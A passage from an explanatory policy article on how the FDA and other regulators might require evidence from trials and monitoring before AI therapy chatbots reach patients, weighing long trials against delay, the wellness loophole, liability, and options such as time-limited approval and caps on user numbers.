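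Lenz, a medical device regulation specialist, says earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to fill some gaps, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. Some of the monitoring ideas may also need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that could do a doctor's job.

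Reuter reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices authorised, urged them to answer the question about monitoring if they answered only one. MedTech Dive reports that, in the FDA's discussions of mental health technology, patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI.

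Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later, and in the meantime it made policy through decisions on individual products. The first AI therapist authorised could therefore set the standard for the rest. Under the FDA's most common review route, called 510(k), a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the first AI therapist were authorised based on an eight-week trial, its competitors would have a good argument that they need no more than that, and perhaps less.

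### Releasing products first under TEMPO

The FDA is trying a version of this trade with supervised products in TEMPO, the pilot that lets Limbic offer Unpacked before authorisation. The agency plans to choose up to 40 companies, about ten in each of four areas of care. It had chosen four by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Two of them, Limbic and SonderMind, work on mental health. SonderMind's app is for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also receiving therapy or medication.

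According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency may ask a company for safety data, reasons to expect a benefit, performance goals for patient outcomes, and a schedule for interim reports, perhaps every six months. Products that could pose a serious risk are not eligible. The FDA may choose not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics review, although Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* says providers must get enhanced consent from patients.

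TEMPO does not certify that a product works. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the devices for the uses in the pilot. Limbic had to supply evidence to join the pilot, and its chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies.

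The pilot could produce very useful safety data, particularly if Limbic logs why its clinicians step in. It is less suited to showing benefit, because people with depression often improve without treatment, so a group could meet a performance goal even if the AI didn't help. If the goal were an average fall of 4 PHQ-9 points in eight weeks, the people on Therabot's waitlist would have met it. Medicare also pays providers in the linked payment program for improved outcomes, so a company could earn money from improvement that would have happened anyway. A comparison with similar Medicare patients outside the pilot would help, though the two groups might differ in ways the records don't show.

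TEMPO can't provide evidence on unsupervised use because it admits only products used with clinician-supervised care. Also, most Medicare patients are over 65, and younger adults may use a chatbot quite differently.

### Rules in the UK, the EU and US states

Fierce Healthcare reports that, in the UK, Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI certified as a Class IIa medical device. An outside body checks the manufacturer's evidence for devices in this medium-risk class, but the rules set no minimum trial length. In 2023, NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, recommended that several digital therapies for depression and anxiety be used, with support from NHS staff, while their makers collected more evidence.

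The EU also has no fixed trial length. Software that guides treatment generally needs approval from an outside body, and the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data after release.

Some US states have gone much further. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bans anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also forbids those professionals from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, so it seems to rule out much supervised use too. A Nevada law from the same year bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care. Utah instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' data.

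The Illinois ban makes no exception for a product with good evidence. A company could run an excellent two-year trial and still be unable to offer its AI therapist there, unless federal authorisation overrode the state law, which is far from certain. This gives companies less reason to run such a trial. A ban that stopped applying to a product once it met a stated standard of evidence would protect people in the meantime and give companies a reason to meet the standard.

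### Arguments for requiring a long trial

The benefit of AI therapy may fade, as it did with guided online CBT, which lost about 70% of its lead over usual care within a year. Insurers also care whether results last. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H told the FDA's advisers that insurers look for lasting engagement and eventual savings, and that they don't yet cover standalone conversational tools.

A benefit that fades can still be worth having. Someone who recovers in March instead of September has six better months, even if the comparison group has caught up by the following year. Antidepressants reach the market without proof that their benefit lasts for years. Fading is therefore a better reason to limit a company's claims than to keep its product off the market. A label could say that the chatbot reduced symptoms over 12 weeks and that its longer-term effects are unknown.

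The stronger argument for a long trial is that some harms take time to appear, which was the advisers' main reason for wanting long trials. Suppose that 5% of users become dependent on a chatbot, but only after six months. A 12-week trial would find none of them, while a trial that still had 337 people in the AI-alone group after a year would find about 17 on average.

Requiring a long trial makes sense for harms like dependence, which could be fairly common but take time to develop. A long trial offers much less reassurance about rare harms like suicide, because finding those takes thousands of users, and in practice most of them will be customers rather than trial participants.

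Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, the consumer group that also criticised Utah's pilots, wanted rigorous clinical trials for any AI therapy tool, and no use by children until the tool had been shown to be safe and effective in adults. He warned that once the FDA authorises an autonomous device, the company may use the authorisation to defend itself against people it has harmed. He also complained that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

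A company's protection from lawsuits depends on its device's route to market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval blocks many state lawsuits over devices that have been through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Devices cleared through 510(k) generally get much less protection. A company that ran the longest trial and went through the strictest review could therefore have the best protection from lawsuits. The argument supports good evidence before authorisation, but a longer trial doesn't solve the problem of compensation. Requiring companies to carry insurance as a condition of authorisation would probably do more.

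Andrew Trister, Verily's chief medical officer, told the advisers that organisations that deploy AI tools usually bear the liability because technology companies have no equivalent of malpractice insurance. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team thought developers should be primarily responsible when their tool directly causes harm.

Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, doubted that an understaffed FDA could monitor products that change frequently. She wanted randomised trials for AI mental health tools and considered 510(k) review inappropriate for them. Leo Celi and a colleague from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested requiring companies to provide an interface through which independent researchers can test their models. Such testing could reduce the burden on FDA staff and would find bad replies, but researchers would still need to follow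 patients to learn what happened to them.

Zuckerman would not accept over-the-counter sale of a device for major depression, even after a good, long trial of the prescription version, because of the risk of suicide and of people medicating themselves. Brooke Trainum, representing the American Psychiatric Association, called for human oversight and restricted access for high-risk uses in addition to controlled research, and said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. That was a little harsh even at the time, since the Therabot trial was randomised and lost very few participants, but it is a fair description of the evidence for treatment without supervision.

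### Arguments against requiring one

**Many people get no care.** Jacobson told the advisers that mental disorders are common, access to care is limited, and rigid rules such as prescription-only use could be a mistake. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, said the institute had found self-guided tools effective for people with mild to moderate depression or anxiety who were receiving no other treatment. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, objected that many of the underlying studies used waitlists or inactive controls.

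The effects of a delay can be roughly estimated. Suppose that 100,000 people a year would use a product, and that it would help 5 more in every 100 of them recover. Delaying it by 18 months would mean 7,500 fewer recoveries. If the product also seriously harmed one user in 1,000, the delay would prevent serious harm to 150 people. People would disagree about whether the recoveries justified the harm, and their answers would depend on how serious the harm was and how long the recoveries lasted.

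The estimate depends mostly on what people would do without the product. If they would have used ChatGPT instead, the extra benefit might be close to nothing, since the ChatMind trial found no significant difference between the two. Those people would then lose very little from a delay. People who are receiving no care and would not use a general chatbot lose the most, so a company that argues from unmet need should show that its product reaches them. The advisers worried that poorer communities would get a chatbot while other people got a human.

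Jacobson and Innolitics both argue that the model will be out of date by the end of a long trial. Innolitics says a study before release tests only one version of the model, and that paying for it before the company has any revenue can bankrupt the company. Innolitics earns money by helping manufacturers through FDA review, but small companies do face this problem.

Zuckerman, by contrast, thinks constant change is a reason for more caution about release, because it makes a system nearly impossible to evaluate. Rapid change also weakens the case for relying on monitoring. If a trial's results no longer apply once the company replaces the model, neither do a year's customer records. Both kinds of evidence need bridging studies to connect them to the new model, and these studies are much more informative if the original version was tested in a randomised trial.

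**People already use untested chatbots.** Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with their mental health. Jacobson said the FDA should take this unregulated use into account. If the rules are too demanding, the public may be left with general chatbots not designed for therapy while purpose-built products remain in trials.

Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, disagrees. Its clinical psychologist Thomas Hull told the advisers that wellness products built on generative AI can remain low risk under current FDA guidance and should not face overly prescriptive new rules. When Torous asked how the company separates wellness from medical use, Hull said the app repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose and that they must combine it with professional care. But in the company's own ten-week study, at least 40% of users were neither in psychotherapy nor taking psychiatric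 medication.

The wellness category is a serious problem for any rule requiring long trials, because a company could avoid a three-year trial by dropping its claim to treat depression and immediately selling its product as a wellness app. A strict rule could then leave people with the same software and less evidence about it. Zuckerman argued that the distinction between wellness and treatment products is flawed because vulnerable users can quickly go from mild problems to a crisis. If she is right, the FDA should judge products by how people use them as well as by what the label claims. Lowering the standard for treatment products to match wellness apps would remove the inconsistency, but it would also give official endorsement to products that haven't earned it.

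**Human therapists don't need individual trials.** Researchers have tested CBT in many randomised trials, so a licensing board only has to check that a therapist can deliver it competently. Patricia Arean has suggested that clinician credentialing could be a model for chatbots, and the FDA is now exploring a similar approach. No comparable body of evidence exists for AI therapy without supervision. Passing an exam in CBT shows that a chatbot can produce the right sentences, but not that patients recover when a machine produces them. If several trials showed that they do, and showed which exam scores predict recovery, competency tests might reasonably replace trials for later products of the same kind, though not for the first ones.

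### Rules between the two extremes

Most of the delay comes from the last part of the follow-up, which makes the choice less stark. The table is based on an assumed year of recruitment and 12 weeks of treatment. Its last column uses the monthly relapse figures from the English study of brief CBT.

| Last result required before release | Wait after the first patient joins | Share of two-year relapses that have happened by then |
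|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks after each patient starts | 15 months | None |
| 6 months | 18 months | About half |
| 12 months | 24 months | About 70% |
| 24 months | 36 months | About 95% |

Extending a trial from 12 weeks to six months delays release by only three months and covers the period when relapses are most frequent, whereas extending it from 12 months to 24 adds a year and covers far fewer relapses. Relapse may follow a different course when patients can keep using a chatbot, but six months also gives some time for dependence to appear. A sensible rule would require six-month results from a randomised trial before release, with follow-up of the same patients continuing after release until the 24-month point.

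Drug regulators divide safety evidence in a similar way. ICH E1, an international guideline, covers drugs for long-term use in conditions that aren't life-threatening. It generally calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. A hundred people are far too few to reveal rare harms, so the guideline leaves companies to find those after release. Depression can be life-threatening, so these figures are better treated as a minimum for an AI therapist than as a target.

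**Time-limited approval** would let a company sell its product for, say, two years, and the permission would lapse unless the company delivered long-term results by then. Germany does something similar with health apps that doctors prescribe. An app can provisionally join the list that public insurers pay for, usually for a year, while its maker gathers evidence of a benefit. Some apps have left the list without that evidence. The German rule decides who pays for an app that is already legal to sell, so removing an app from the list is easier than withdrawing an AI therapist from the market would be.

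Withdrawing the product would be difficult because some patients would rely on it. Suppose a company with 200,000 users reports at two years that its chatbot does no better than the sham. A regulator would have to take it away from all of them, including those who feel it keeps them well, and would face pressure to grant an extension. The approval should therefore set out how the service would close, including a notice period and referrals for people who need other care.

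A company should have to finish recruiting for the long trial before it sells the product. Once the product is on sale, people in the control group can buy it, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they may get a sham. Abrams's complaint about approving first and evaluating later applies here. Even if recruitment finishes first, some control patients would start using the product during the second year, which would make the 24-month comparison somewhat less clear. Researchers would have to record who had bought it.

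Releasing AI therapy only for mild cases is the option closest to the advisers' views. The older trials of online CBT also support it, since human guidance seemed to add very little for patients with milder depression. But people with mild symptoms also have the least to gain, so a small risk of harm matters more for them.

Keeping the product to mild cases is the harder problem. Zuckerman doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings, so a warning on the label would do little. The software could give users the PHQ-9 every two weeks and refer anyone who scored 15 or higher to a clinician. Some users would understate their symptoms to avoid losing a chatbot they had come to depend on, so the referral should add a clinician without ending their access to it.

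**A limit on the number of users** would deal best with rare harms. Suppose that a product seriously harms one user in 1,000 each year. If the regulator allowed 3,000 users in the first year and followed them all, about three would be seriously harmed, compared with about 1,000 if a million people had used it. The regulator would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one case to investigate. If the product's record was good, the regulator could raise the limit to 30,000 in the second year. Companies would dislike the lost revenue, and people on the waiting list could reasonably complain. But the limit would need to last only until the registry had enough data, and unlike a longer trial, it would produce information about the people who actually use the product.

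The FDA may not have the power to impose expiry dates or limits on users, and its discussion paper leaves open whether its ideas would need new law. The agency may find it easier to begin with a pilot. In its TEMPO pilot, it agrees not to enforce some requirements, and companies accept conditions in return. A later pilot for unsupervised therapy could work the same way and require companies to complete a six-month randomised trial before joining.
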